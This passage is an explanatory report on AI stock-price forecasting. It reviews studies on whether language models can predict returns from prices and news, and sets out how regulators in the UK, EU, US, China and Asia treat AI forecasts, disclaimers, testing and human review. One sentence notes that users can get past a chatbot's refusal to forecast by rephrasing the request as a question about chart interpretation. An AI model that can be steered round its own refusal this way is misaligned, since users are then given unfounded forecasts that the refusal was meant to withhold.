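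| Checking and explaining | Failed correction | Stated the corrected return on equity but still used the wrong one |
| | Uneven effort | Did full calculations for some companies and simplified ones for others |
| | Default answer | Gave every bank a score of 0.85 |
| | Partly read document | Read a small part of a file in one query and all of it in another |
| | Arbitrary adjustment | Cut a score from 0.58 to 0.55 for "uncertainty" |
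| | Unexplained score | Gave 0.72 but could not reproduce the factors or weights |

The researchers found fewer errors in later versions of the chatbots, but all four broad types still occurred in January 2026. They do not say how often each error occurred.

Some recommend making the chatbot show its calculations and sources, having it check its own results, and keeping a knowledgeable person in charge. Seeing the calculations helps a reader catch a wrong total or an old price, but it helps less in judging the forecast itself, because a correctly calculated score can still have no relation to next month's return.

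### Real and fake news in PriceSeer

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of extra information more directly by adding it to the price histories in PriceSeer. They gave the models ten recent news articles about each stock, five common technical indicators, or both. They also had DeepSeek-V3.2 write fake versions of the articles with altered numbers, invented details and exaggerated language. The table shows the average price error of the six models.

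| Information supplied | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 2.35% | 2.80% | 4.82% |
| Prices and indicators | 2.28% | 2.82% | 4.93% |
| Prices and real news | 2.15% | 2.94% | 5.56% |
| Prices and fake news | 2.45% | 3.11% | 5.24% |
| Prices, indicators and real news | 2.21% | 2.90% | 5.27% |
| Prices, indicators and fake news | 2.44% | 2.88% | 4.99% |

Real news reduced the three-day error by 0.20 percentage points but increased the ten-day error by 0.73 points. One plausible reason for the increase is that the models forecast larger moves after reading news. If the price then moves the other way or hardly moves, forecasting a large move produces a larger error than forecasting a price close to the last one.

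In tests by Liang and colleagues, adding fake news always made forecast errors larger than using the same inputs without any news. They suggest that fake news can become slightly beneficial over longer periods, as models learn to discount it, but at ten days the errors were smaller only in comparison with real news.

All these forecasts seem to start from the same day, so the results show how news affected forecasts in only one fortnight. The study reports the hit rate only for forecasts made from prices alone, so we can't tell whether news improved it.

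### Forecasts from headlines

The evidence that news helps is stronger when a model judges headlines about many companies over many days. In the best-known study, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023), GPT-4 judged headlines published after its knowledge cutoff. A portfolio based on its answers would have gained on about 90% of days if it could have captured the market's initial reaction.

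The 90% hit rate does not apply to single shares. If returns follow a bell curve, a forecaster who is right about 55% of shares would make money on about 90% of days by trading 100 shares with independent returns. Ordinary investors could not have earned this return, because the price had already reacted by the time they could trade.

GPT-4's scores also predicted a smaller drift in prices after the initial reaction, especially for small companies and bad news. An investor could in principle trade on this drift, but the profit would disappear if buying and selling again cost 0.2%. Small companies, where the drift was stronger, also have the most expensive shares to trade. Zhang and Zhang estimate that the difficulty of trading small US shares adds an average cost of about 0.2%, based on five days in October 2025.

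Later studies have checked whether look-ahead bias explains such results. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) repeated the test with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each one-step increase in the model's headline rating was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day, but the headlines predate the model's training cutoff, so recall may have contributed.

*DatedGPT* (2026) used models trained only on text from before each test year. Their headline signals earned 86% as much as those of similar models that had also seen later text. The figure was 91% for a second family of models and 61% for a third. Most of the signals' earnings before trading costs therefore seem not to depend on having seen later text.

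The strictest recent test found nothing that an investor could still trade on. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) fixed their hypotheses and trading rules before looking at any outcomes from the test period, January to July 2026. They used decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. At 9:15 each morning, 15 minutes before the New York market opened, the models read the news about S&P 500 companies published since the previous close.

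The scores from three commercial models had an average daily rank correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight price move, which is modest but statistically clear. Their correlation with the move from the opening to the close was about zero. The models had scored the news correctly, but the opening price already reflected it. Some of the overnight move had happened before 9:15, because shares also trade outside normal hours.

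Look-ahead bias would, if anything, have raised these correlations, because the commercial models came out in October 2026, after the test period, and could often tell which company the news was about even though the researchers had removed its name.

Dehkordi and colleagues also gave models the day's news and price move after the close and asked whether the market had reacted too little or too much. One model judged the move too small in 5,021 cases, but prices had still not caught up 20 trading days later.

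These results are compatible with those of Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found the later drift mainly in small companies, and the S&P 500 contains only large ones. They also found that the strategy's returns fell as more investors adopted language models, so the same signal may have been less profitable by 2026.

*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's reading of the news can help predict the overall market's returns. But even knowing the news in advance may not be enough. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before betting on the market. They were right 51.5% of the time, about 45% of them lost money, and 16% lost everything. The same news can be good or bad for shares depending on what investors expected. For example, a strong jobs report may signal healthy growth or make higher interest rates more likely.

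### Why text may suit these models better

Other traders can already see past prices, but reading hundreds of documents about a company and judging what they imply takes them much longer. Lopez-Lira and Tang explain their results with a market model in which investors can process only a limited amount of information and so underreact to some news.

*ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Companies with better outlook scores from language models tended to have higher returns over the next month. The link was stronger for companies that many professional analysts follow, whereas it should have been weaker for them if inattention were the cause. Lehner and Lopez-Lira suggest that the difficulty is in combining information scattered across many documents.

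A headline also often indicates a direction by itself. "Regulator rejects the company's only drug" is bad news whatever the share price did last week. But a 3% rise may continue or reverse, and the model can't tell which by understanding English better.

### Training a model to recognise breakouts

In *FinLLM-B*, Zhang, Yoshie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for a chart-reading task, distinguishing true breakouts from false ones. They count a breakout as true if the closing price stays beyond its earlier range for two consecutive periods.

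FinLLM-B doesn't work from OHLC data. It receives minute-by-minute tables for S&P 500 futures that show how many orders buyers and sellers placed at each price. It then answers three questions:

- Is the price breaking out upwards or downwards?
- What was the highest price in the previous ten periods, or the lowest if the breakout is downwards?
- Beyond that price, are there more buy orders or more sell orders?

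A second model turns the answers into a report and a verdict. The training data for the three questions consisted of only 60 examples.

| Model | Direction | Highest or lowest price | Stronger side | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.5% | 13.5% | 52.3% | 4.3% |
| FinLLM-B | 95.0% | 89.4% | 70.0% | 59.5% |

The last column is the product of the other three, which assumes that errors on the three questions are independent. For FinLLM-B, 0.95 × 0.894 × 0.70 = 0.595. This 59.5% isn't a hit rate for forecasts, because it doesn't measure how often the price stayed beyond its range.

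The training clearly improved the reading of tables, a task on which GPT-4 did very badly. But each test had only 40 samples, and repeating them ten times added no new market situations. An ordinary program could also find the highest price in a table or count the orders without error. The reported scores don't measure whether more buy orders predict a lasting breakout, which is a harder problem. Wang's trained control had the same limitation, because it learned to recognise patterns in artificial charts, where Wang had set what each pattern meant.

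### Models trained on market data

Dehkordi and colleagues instead trained a model on outcomes, fine-tuning Laya, an open decision model, on news and returns from July 2024 to June 2025. In each of the next two quarters, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.06 with the day's price moves. Those two quarters alone would have suggested that the model could forecast. In the 2026 test, however, the correlation fell to 0.020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

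The small remaining signal was unprofitable after trading costs. A strategy that bought and sold at the open and closed its positions the same day traded about 4.4 times its capital daily, so a cost of 0.1% per trade took 0.44% of its capital a day. This lowered its Sharpe ratio from 0.35 to −6.03.

Other developers train models on prices alone. Kronos, released in 2025, converts candlestick data into tokens and predicts the next ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next words. The GPT model that earned 119% a year before trading costs used a similar method on daily returns.

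Such a model can learn a lot about candles without learning to predict whether the price will rise or fall. For instance, large moves cluster, so after several long candles it can correctly predict another long one without being able to predict its direction. Realistic simulated charts are therefore weak evidence that the model can forecast direction.

Time-series foundation models, such as TimesFM and Chronos, learn from many kinds of numerical data, including data unrelated to finance. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) points out that the seasonal patterns and trends they learn from this data don't necessarily help rank stocks by future return. It therefore compares the original models with versions fine-tuned on financial data and with models trained on financial data from the start. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*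 (2026) compares six pretrained models with five that learn from each stock's own history. Both comparisons are needed because a pretrained model can score well for reasons other than its pretraining.

Nothing Tan and colleagues tested on stocks, including TimesFM 3.0 and Chronos-2, beat repeating the last price. Dehkordi and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on price, volume and company size alone. The rank correlation between its forecasts and the day's price moves was near zero in late 2025 and again in 2026.

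## Who is protected when an AI system gives a price forecast?

Suppose an investor uploads a chart of a company's shares, asks "will it rise?", and gets the answer that a rise is 75% likely. The investor buys £5,000 of the shares, the price falls 20%, and the investor loses £1,000. Whether anyone owes the investor any of that money depends mainly on who gave the forecast, whether they tailored it to the investor, and which country's law applies. The quality of the forecast matters little.

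A price forecast could come from a general-purpose chatbot, an AI tool in a broker's app, or a website or chat group that sells "AI stock picks". The table shows the rules that usually apply to company shares. The rules for cryptocurrencies and futures can differ.

| | General-purpose chatbot | Broker's AI tool | Seller of "AI stock picks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Unregulated, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulated service; counts as advice if it makes a personal recommendation | Needs authorisation if its main purpose is to tip particular shares |
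| EU | Probably not advice unless the answer is personal | Advice if it makes a personal recommendation | Not advice if everyone gets the same picks, but rules on fair presentation apply |
| US | Unsettled | Any recommendation must be in the customer's best interest | Must register as an adviser, unless the picks are an impersonal, regular publication |
| China | Unsettled | Broker needs a licence to advise | Needs a licence, even to sell price forecasts alone |

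### What turns a forecast into advice?

Financial regulators generally separate information, such as "the share closed above its 20-day average", from advice, such as "buy it now". A trend forecast falls between the two because it gives an opinion about the price without telling anyone what to do. Context helps determine which it is closer to, and someone who asks whether a share will rise is usually deciding whether to buy it.

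EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular investment. A recommendation is personal if the adviser presents it as suitable for the investor or bases it on the investor's circumstances. A chart contains no information about the investor, so a reply based only on a chart is unlikely to qualify. But if the investor adds "I'm 62 and this is half my pension", and the reply takes that into account, it looks much more like a personal recommendation. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations may have such details even when the investor sends only a chart.

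The UK uses the same test for most authorised firms, but a wider one for everyone else. A business without authorisation may not advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice isn't personal. An unauthorised chatbot developer therefore can't avoid the rule just by showing that the chatbot had no information about the user.

The FCA nevertheless treats general-purpose chatbots as unregulated. According to the notes to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, these tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision-making". A tool that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit.

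The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He argues that it deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". His objection has some force, because UK financial regulation generally depends on what a business does. If a chatbot tells thousands of people a day whether to buy particular shares, it is not obvious why the developer's broader purpose should determine whether the rules apply.

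It can be unclear who counts as giving the advice. The FCA's guidance on older trading software treats "buy", "sell" or "hold" signals as advice from the supplier, unless the user controls the settings and inputs enough to have generated the signals themselves. An investor who picks the chart and writes the question has some of that control, but does not control how the model gets from the chart to an answer such as "75%".

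US law excludes genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation from its definition of an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to stock-tipping newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary. The UK exemption for publishers is narrower and doesn't cover a publication whose main purpose is to give investment advice. A weekly list of AI stock picks could therefore be exempt in the US but need authorisation in the UK.

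Chatbots fit the American exclusion poorly because they write each reply for one person when that person asks. But a developer counts as an adviser only if it is in the business of advising on securities for compensation, and a monthly fee for a tool that also writes emails and code may not qualify as such compensation.

Chinese rules deal with price forecasts most directly. Since 2013, the China Securities Regulatory Commission has treated software that predicts the price trend of specific securities as investment consulting if the supplier profits from it directly or indirectly. Investment consulting requires a licence. Software that only compiles market information or historical statistics is exempt. Read literally, the rule could cover a general chatbot with paying subscribers, but it was written about a decade before such chatbots existed.

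### Who bears the loss?

If the forecast came from a general-purpose chatbot, the investor will almost certainly bear the whole £1,000 loss. The FCA says UK investors who rely on such a chatbot aren't covered if things go wrong. The investor therefore can't use the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays some claims against failed firms. The investor could try to sue the developer, but would probably have to overcome a disclaimer in the terms of use and show that the forecast, rather than their own decision, caused the loss.

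A broker's customer has better protection, but not against a forecast just being wrong. If the tool recommended that a retired customer put half their savings into one share, the broker might have to pay compensation for unsuitable advice. If it only displayed a trend forecast, the customer would need to show some other failing, such as a misleading presentation. US customers can usually take a broker to arbitration on similar grounds. Investor compensation funds in the US and the EU mostly replace cash or shares that go missing when a firm fails, so they wouldn't cover a loss from following a forecast.

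Even a perfectly calibrated 75% forecast is wrong a quarter of the time, so a bad outcome is little evidence of bad advice. This is a good reason not to compensate people for every wrong forecast. Liability depends instead on how the firm arrived at the recommendation and presented it. This works reasonably well for human advisers, but it doesn't protect customers when a firm follows every procedure and its forecasting tool has no skill.

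Customers of a stock-pick seller may have legal rights they can't use. In the UK, someone who pays an unauthorised adviser can generally reclaim the fee, because the contract is unenforceable against them. But the seller may be anonymous, abroad or out of money. Chinese law forbids even licensed consultants from agreeing to share a client's losses, so a seller there who promises to cover losses from a failed pick is breaking the rules.

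### Warnings and false claims

Regulators have warned investors about AI forecasts for several years. In January 2024, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published an advisory, *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*, telling customers that AI can't predict the future. The same month, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other US regulators issued an alert about fraudsters who claim that AI can pick guaranteed winners. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) warned in March 2025 that publicly available AI tools may give inaccurate or outdated information and are not authorised to give investment advice. Chinese regulators and exchanges have also warned about people who use "AI stock picks" to attract victims.

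The FCA tells young investors that AI can provide only historical data and "cannot predict how your investment will perform". This is a little too strong if taken literally, because past prices have slight predictive value, but it is sound guidance for someone using a chatbot to interpret a price chart.

Most enforcement so far has concerned false claims about the technology. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it could not do this. Global Predictions had falsely advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. The charge against Delphia would not have applied if it had built the system it described and the forecasts had been bad.

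Some sellers do no forecasting at all. Cornelius Steynberg, who ran a South African company called Mirror Trading International, collected bitcoin worth more than $1.7 billion, supposedly for a trading bot to invest. In 2023, a US court ordered him to repay $1.7 billion and pay an equal penalty. The CFTC routinely cautions that such orders may not return any money to victims, because the wrongdoer may not have it. In December 2025, the SEC brought a case against several supposed investment clubs that drew people in with AI-generated tips in chat groups, then steered them to fake cryptocurrency platforms. The SEC put the losses at about $14 million or more.

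People who publish AI forecasts can also face penalties. In June 2026, the press reported a penalty in Sichuan for an AI-written article containing misleading market predictions. China's Securities Law forbids anyone, licensed or not, to spread false or misleading information that disrupts the market. An author who posts a chatbot's forecast as market news may therefore be liable even if they never offered anyone advice. An investor who privately asks a chatbot for a forecast has no comparable protection, because nobody has published it.

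### What do investors think they are covered for?

Many investors don't know the limits of the protection. On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some in the next year. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI to help with investing.

| Belief or attitude | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust AI tools | 56% |
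| Trust social media influencers | 29% |
| Know that AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
| Wrongly believe AI-generated financial information is regulated | 44% |
| Think it is fine to invest based only on AI output | 38% |
| Wrongly expect compensation if AI advice goes wrong | 32% |

With 666 respondents, the sampling error on the 44% is about four percentage points either way, assuming a random sample. The wording of the question may matter more. Someone whose broker offers an AI tool could reasonably say that AI-generated financial information is regulated, because information from that tool largely is. The 38% who think it is fine to rely on AI alone may not all do so, although two-thirds of respondents expected to rely on AI more over the next year.

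Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not always make people cautious. Of the respondents, 73% knew it could be inaccurate and 38% thought it was fine to rely on nothing else, so at least 11% held both views. They may think the errors are rare or that they can spot them. Neither belief is safe for a price forecast, because investors can't check the forecast until the price has moved.

A larger survey, which the FCA commissioned in April, asked 5,026 consumers about a general-purpose AI tool that gives advice on investment options. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal way to seek redress, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Some of the other 60% may have been unsure rather than expecting compensation.

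### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The FCA's board had already asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official there, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. In *The Mills Review*, published on 6 July, Mills (2026) found the overall regulatory framework sound but recommended that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose chatbots within three to six months. About 26% of consumers in the report's research trusted such tools for financial advice.

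The proposed review would examine how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Lawyers would look at when guidance in a conversation becomes advice, and whether a general tool gives advice "by way of business", a condition for needing authorisation under UK law. They would also consider the rules on promoting investments and arranging deals. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to change the boundary of what is regulated, or change nothing.

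Mills places AI tools on a scale of five human roles, from an "operator" who uses AI as a tool to an "observer" who monitors an AI that acts alone. A chart forecast belongs in the middle, where the AI recommends and the person decides. Mills considers the existing rules effective up to that point and expects problems when AI systems prepare or make the trades. But those rules only protect customers if they apply to the company giving the recommendation. People who ask a general chatbot about a chart already lack that protection.

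Mills also describes ways chatbot companies might earn money from financial questions, such as referral fees and paid placement. If a broker paid a developer for each customer, for example, the developer would profit when an optimistic forecast persuaded someone to open an account and trade, whether or not the price rose.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response on 19 October in a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its existing work. Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), she said the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clear, "not simply to expand our remit".

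Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed that the regulator would not push for new AI legislation despite the risks, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so the regulator is at least addressing companies it does not authorise.

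Disclaimers could correct the belief that a chatbot's answer is regulated. They are less likely to fix overconfidence in the forecast, since most respondents already knew that AI could be wrong. A reply can also say "this is not financial advice" and still give a 75% chance of a price rise with no basis for the number.

### Should general chatbots come under the rules?

The consumer-protection case for widening regulation is that users can't judge these forecasts. A confident answer that cites several technical indicators looks much the same whether or not it has any predictive value, and the user bears the loss if it doesn't. A developer that had to answer complaints would have a financial reason to test its model's forecasts or stop the model from giving them.

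Financial firms also want equal treatment. If a broker's tool and a chatbot give the same recommendation, only the broker has to meet the duties of an authorised firm and pay for complaints. The law firm TLT calls this an uneven playing field in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, also wants equal treatment, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. The difference in treatment is real, though PIMFA's members would gain from tighter rules on chatbots because they compete with free ones.

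The main drawback of regulation would be losing access to cheap guidance. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, and a chatbot can explain fees, diversification or a pension statement at any hour for little or nothing. The consumer group Which? sees possible benefits in easier searching and better matching of products to people, but warns of poor-quality and misleading information. If developers were liable for anything resembling advice, many would probably have their chatbots refuse most questions about money. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, doubts that chatbots would make up for the lack of advice anyway. He told International Adviser that AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a genuine understanding of the client.

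General tools would also be hard to police. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a regulator's test may not show what a user will get. If a chatbot refuses to forecast, the user can try to get around the refusal by asking how a chart reader would interpret the pattern. Anyone with a good enough computer can also run a freely downloadable model, in which case there is no service provider to regulate.

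The argument about lost access is weak for price forecasts. Chatbots have shown no reliable ability to predict a share's direction from its past prices, so users would lose very little if they could no longer get such forecasts. The argument is much stronger for explanations of financial products, where a chatbot can be useful and the user can often check the answer. This favours a narrow rule on forecasts and buy or sell signals for particular investments over one that covers every conversation about money. The UK could use its Designated Activities Regime, which Mills suggests as a way to target specific activities without requiring full authorisation. People would still find ways around such a rule, but most users who paste in a chart are not trying to evade it.

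Cheaper regulated help could also reduce the demand for chatbot advice. UK firms can already apply to offer "targeted support", recommendations for groups of customers with similar characteristics. From 2 June 2027, new FCA rules will also make it easier to advise on a single decision about pensions or savings (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*). The Association of British Insurers (ABI) wants simple advice services to be a safer alternative to unregulated AI tools, but says firms need to be able to run them profitably. Such services might help someone decide whether to invest. They are unlikely to tell anyone whether a particular share will rise next month, so people with that question will probably keep asking chatbots.

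## What disclosure, testing and oversight do regulators and firms require or propose?

A broker whose AI tool forecasts prices has duties that mostly don't apply to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. Since 2024, regulators in several countries have explained how those duties apply to AI, and some AI developers have set their own conditions. Most of the regulators' texts interpret existing rules, so whether a measure is compulsory often depends on whether an older rule requires it.

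### Which texts are binding?

In May 2024, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which offers "initial guidance" to firms that serve retail investors. The guidance interprets MiFID II, which is binding and is the EU's main law on investment services. It also covers employees who use ChatGPT or similar tools at work, even if their managers don't know about it.

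Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024. According to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), the circular took effect immediately and gives guidance on obligations that licensed firms already have. It also covers firms that use another company's language model, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI language*.

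In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers. FINRA's *GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of its annual report for 2026, published in December 2025, lists tests, logs and reviews that firms "may want to consider". These steps are optional, but FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. A broker that let an untested chatbot recommend shares could be violating Rule 3110, even if it broke no rule specific to AI.

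The SEC came closest to a new American rule in July 2023, when it proposed that brokers and advisers deal with conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technologies, including AI, when they interact with investors. The rule was meant to stop firms from using these technologies to steer investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said in its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that any future action would start with a new proposal.

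The rule might have covered a tool that gave optimistic forecasts to generate trading fees, but it would have done little about a useless tool that created no conflict of interest. The SEC can still inspect firms' use of AI under existing law. Its examination priorities, announced in October, include "emerging technologies, including super intelligence" (SEC, 2026), but the priorities create no new duties.

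The newest guidelines are Singapore's, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The parts on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027 and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS had originally proposed a 12-month transition, as Linklaters' *Singapore* reports, so firms got an extra year for the life cycle controls. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when assessing that institution's risks.

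The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are the world's securities regulators, can't bind firms, but its 2021 guidance encouraged regulators to require testing, disclosure and a responsible senior manager for AI systems. In March 2025, it published a consultation report on AI uses and risks in capital markets.

### Disclosure

ESMA expects firms to tell clients when they are interacting with a chatbot, and to be open about AI's role in investment decisions. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot developers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. These measures do little for someone who uploads a chart to ChatGPT, since that person already knows they are using AI.

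A warning that the answer may be wrong is more relevant. The SFC expects firms in Hong Kong to give clients one, and the FCA has asked developers of general-purpose chatbots for disclaimers but has not required them. The detailed rules under MiFID II already require any forecast of an investment's performance to carry a prominent warning that such forecasts are not a reliable indicator of future performance.

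Some brokers have gone further than a general warning. When the US broker Public introduced Alpha, a research assistant based on GPT-4, it said in a notice that the tool was experimental and might be inaccurate, and that its answers should not be the basis for any investment decision. But customers could use Alpha in the same app in which they bought shares, so Public could not reasonably expect them to ignore its answers when investing.

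The best evidence on whether such warnings work comes from advertisements for investment funds. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, showed people an advertisement for a fund with high past returns. The warning required by US rules neither made them less willing to invest nor lowered the returns they expected. A stronger warning, that high past returns generally don't persist, was much more effective.

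The experiment predates chatbots, but the mistake it studied is close to the one that chart forecasts encourage. A disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes" resembles the weak warning, and most of the young investors in the FCA's survey already knew that. A strong warning would say something like "tests have not shown that this tool can predict share prices". Showing the tool's track record might work better still. For example, if a broker's tool had given a 75% chance of success 500 times and been right 255 times, the broker could show that record beside each new 75% forecast. Nobody seems to have tested a disclaimer of this kind on chatbot users, and firms have a commercial incentive not to volunteer one.

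### Testing before and after launch

ESMA expects firms to test their AI tools for accuracy, fairness and reliability in various market scenarios, and to run periodic stress tests under extreme conditions. Before a tool gives information to clients, the firm should check the accuracy of the data the tool uses. Afterwards, the firm should check the information given to clients, and do so often enough to catch errors. The amount of testing should depend on the risk, so a tool that helps choose investments needs more testing than one that answers questions about opening hours.

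FINRA suggests similar tests of accuracy and reliability, followed by continuing checks on prompts and answers. It mentions hallucinations and drift, in which a model's answers get worse as its training data become outdated. In Hong Kong, firms that develop or customise a model must validate its results before using it, according to Freshfields. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes a toolkit that MAS published for firms in Singapore in March 2026, which includes a handbook on managing AI risks.

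These checks work well for finding invented prices and misread tables, because a tester can compare each answer with the data, but less well for judging how good a forecast is. The table compares what ESMA and FINRA ask for with the tests that earlier sections showed to be necessary.

| Kind of test | ESMA's 2024 statement | FINRA's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Expected | Suggested |
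| Continuing checks after launch | Expected | Suggested |
| Stress tests in extreme markets | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Comparison with a no-skill baseline | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Testing on prices from after the knowledge cutoff | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Calibration of stated probabilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A broker could therefore do everything on ESMA's list and still approve a tool with no forecasting skill. Even in a test of thousands of forecasts on share prices from 2015 to 2023, look-ahead bias could inflate the hit rate, and predicting a rise every time might have scored nearly as well.

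Stress tests are especially prone to look-ahead bias because the natural test case is a past crash, and famous crashes are among the episodes a model is most likely to recognise. Artificial price histories, like those in Wang's experiments, would avoid this problem. They could also show whether the tool's forecasts become overconfident in a turbulent market, though not whether it would forecast a real one correctly.

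The ESMA and FINRA texts don't mention baselines, perhaps because they cover many uses of AI, most of which don't involve forecasting. FINRA reports that the most common use among its firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them. Regulators don't need to address knowledge cutoffs for a chatbot that summarises a contract.

Older rules on forecasts may constrain language models' price predictions more than the new texts on AI do. MiFID II's detailed rules require firms to base performance forecasts on reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, and not on simulated past performance. FINRA has long banned "exaggerated or unwarranted" forecasts in brokers' communications with the public. A regulator could argue that "75% likely to rise" is unwarranted if the firm has never checked how often its 75% forecasts come true. However, the rules don't specify what evidence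 would be enough, and a firm might offer a flawed backtest.

Checks after launch can detect an invented price with one comparison to the actual price, but they need many forecasts to detect a small drop in accuracy. If a tool's true hit rate fell from 53% to 50%, a firm would need about 1,100 independent forecasts for the drop to equal two standard errors. The developer may replace the underlying model before the firm has collected that many.

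### Human review

Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* explains that the SFC classes investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses of a language model because misinformation could harm clients. For these uses, firms must take extra measures, such as validating the model, reviewing it regularly and keeping "a human in the loop", according to DigiconAsia. Under the circular, this means that a person checks the facts in an answer before the client receives it.

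Such a check is hard to combine with a chatbot that replies within seconds. A Hong Kong broker could have the model draft a forecast for an adviser to review and send on. If the model answers clients directly, nobody can check each reply first. DigiconAsia also points out that the line between internal and client-facing tools is unclear, because a tool that only employees use may still shape what clients are told. For example, an adviser might base a recommendation on a model's faulty summary of a company's accounts.

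FINRA lists human review of AI answers as one option. ESMA does not ask for a person to approve each recommendation, but it warns that firms and clients may rely too heavily on AI. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few American firms have clear policies on human oversight, even though they are using AI more than ever.

### A misdated meeting in a Chinese research report

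Review can miss factual errors, as a report by the Chinese broker Founder Securities shows. In June 2026, its property analysts wrote that a meeting of China's State Council on 7 June had ordered new measures to support the housing market. No such meeting took place that day, and the nearest actual meeting, on 5 June, was not about property. The wording matched the official account of a meeting exactly two years earlier, according to 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily), in *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026).

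The newspaper did not establish the cause. People in the industry suspect that an AI tool picked up old text with an altered date from the internet and that the analysts didn't check it. A person copying from the same web page could have made the same mistake. In either case, the firm's review missed an error that anyone could have found by checking the government's website. An investor who believed the report would have expected new government support.

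Four months later, the Securities Association of China, the brokers' industry body, sent its members a report on their research in 2025. The association found that brokers had generally not defined what analysts could use AI for and had no rules for AI-generated material. Some analysts had used false AI-generated content in public without checking it. 证券时报 (Securities Times), in *个别分析师发表片面观点！中证协点名研报乱象，杜绝博眼球行为*, gives the fullest account.

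The association recommends that brokers check AI output for truth, logic and compliance, and that they ban analysts from adopting unchecked AI-generated data, opinions, market projections or conclusions. Sources disagree on whether this is binding. *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* (Li Jianfeng, 2026) describes it as an explicit ban written into industry norms, whereas Securities Times reports that the association offered its suggestions for firms' reference. The second description fits better, because the recommendations appear in a statistical report rather than a rulebook.

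The recommendation is clear about data but less clear about market projections. An analyst can check today whether a closing price is right, but has to wait until next month to see whether a share rises as forecast. Until then, checking the forecast can only mean examining the facts and reasoning behind it, or the record of the tool that made it.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

Chinese brokers published 205,503 research reports in 2025 and had 308 quality reviewers and 261 compliance reviewers at the end of that year. If each group divided the reports equally and every reviewer worked 250 eight-hour days, a quality reviewer would have had about three hours for each report and a compliance reviewer about two and a half. That is enough time to confirm the date of a meeting but not to trace every figure in a long report to its source. Reviewers would have had less time per report in busy periods,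 such as the weeks when companies publish their results.

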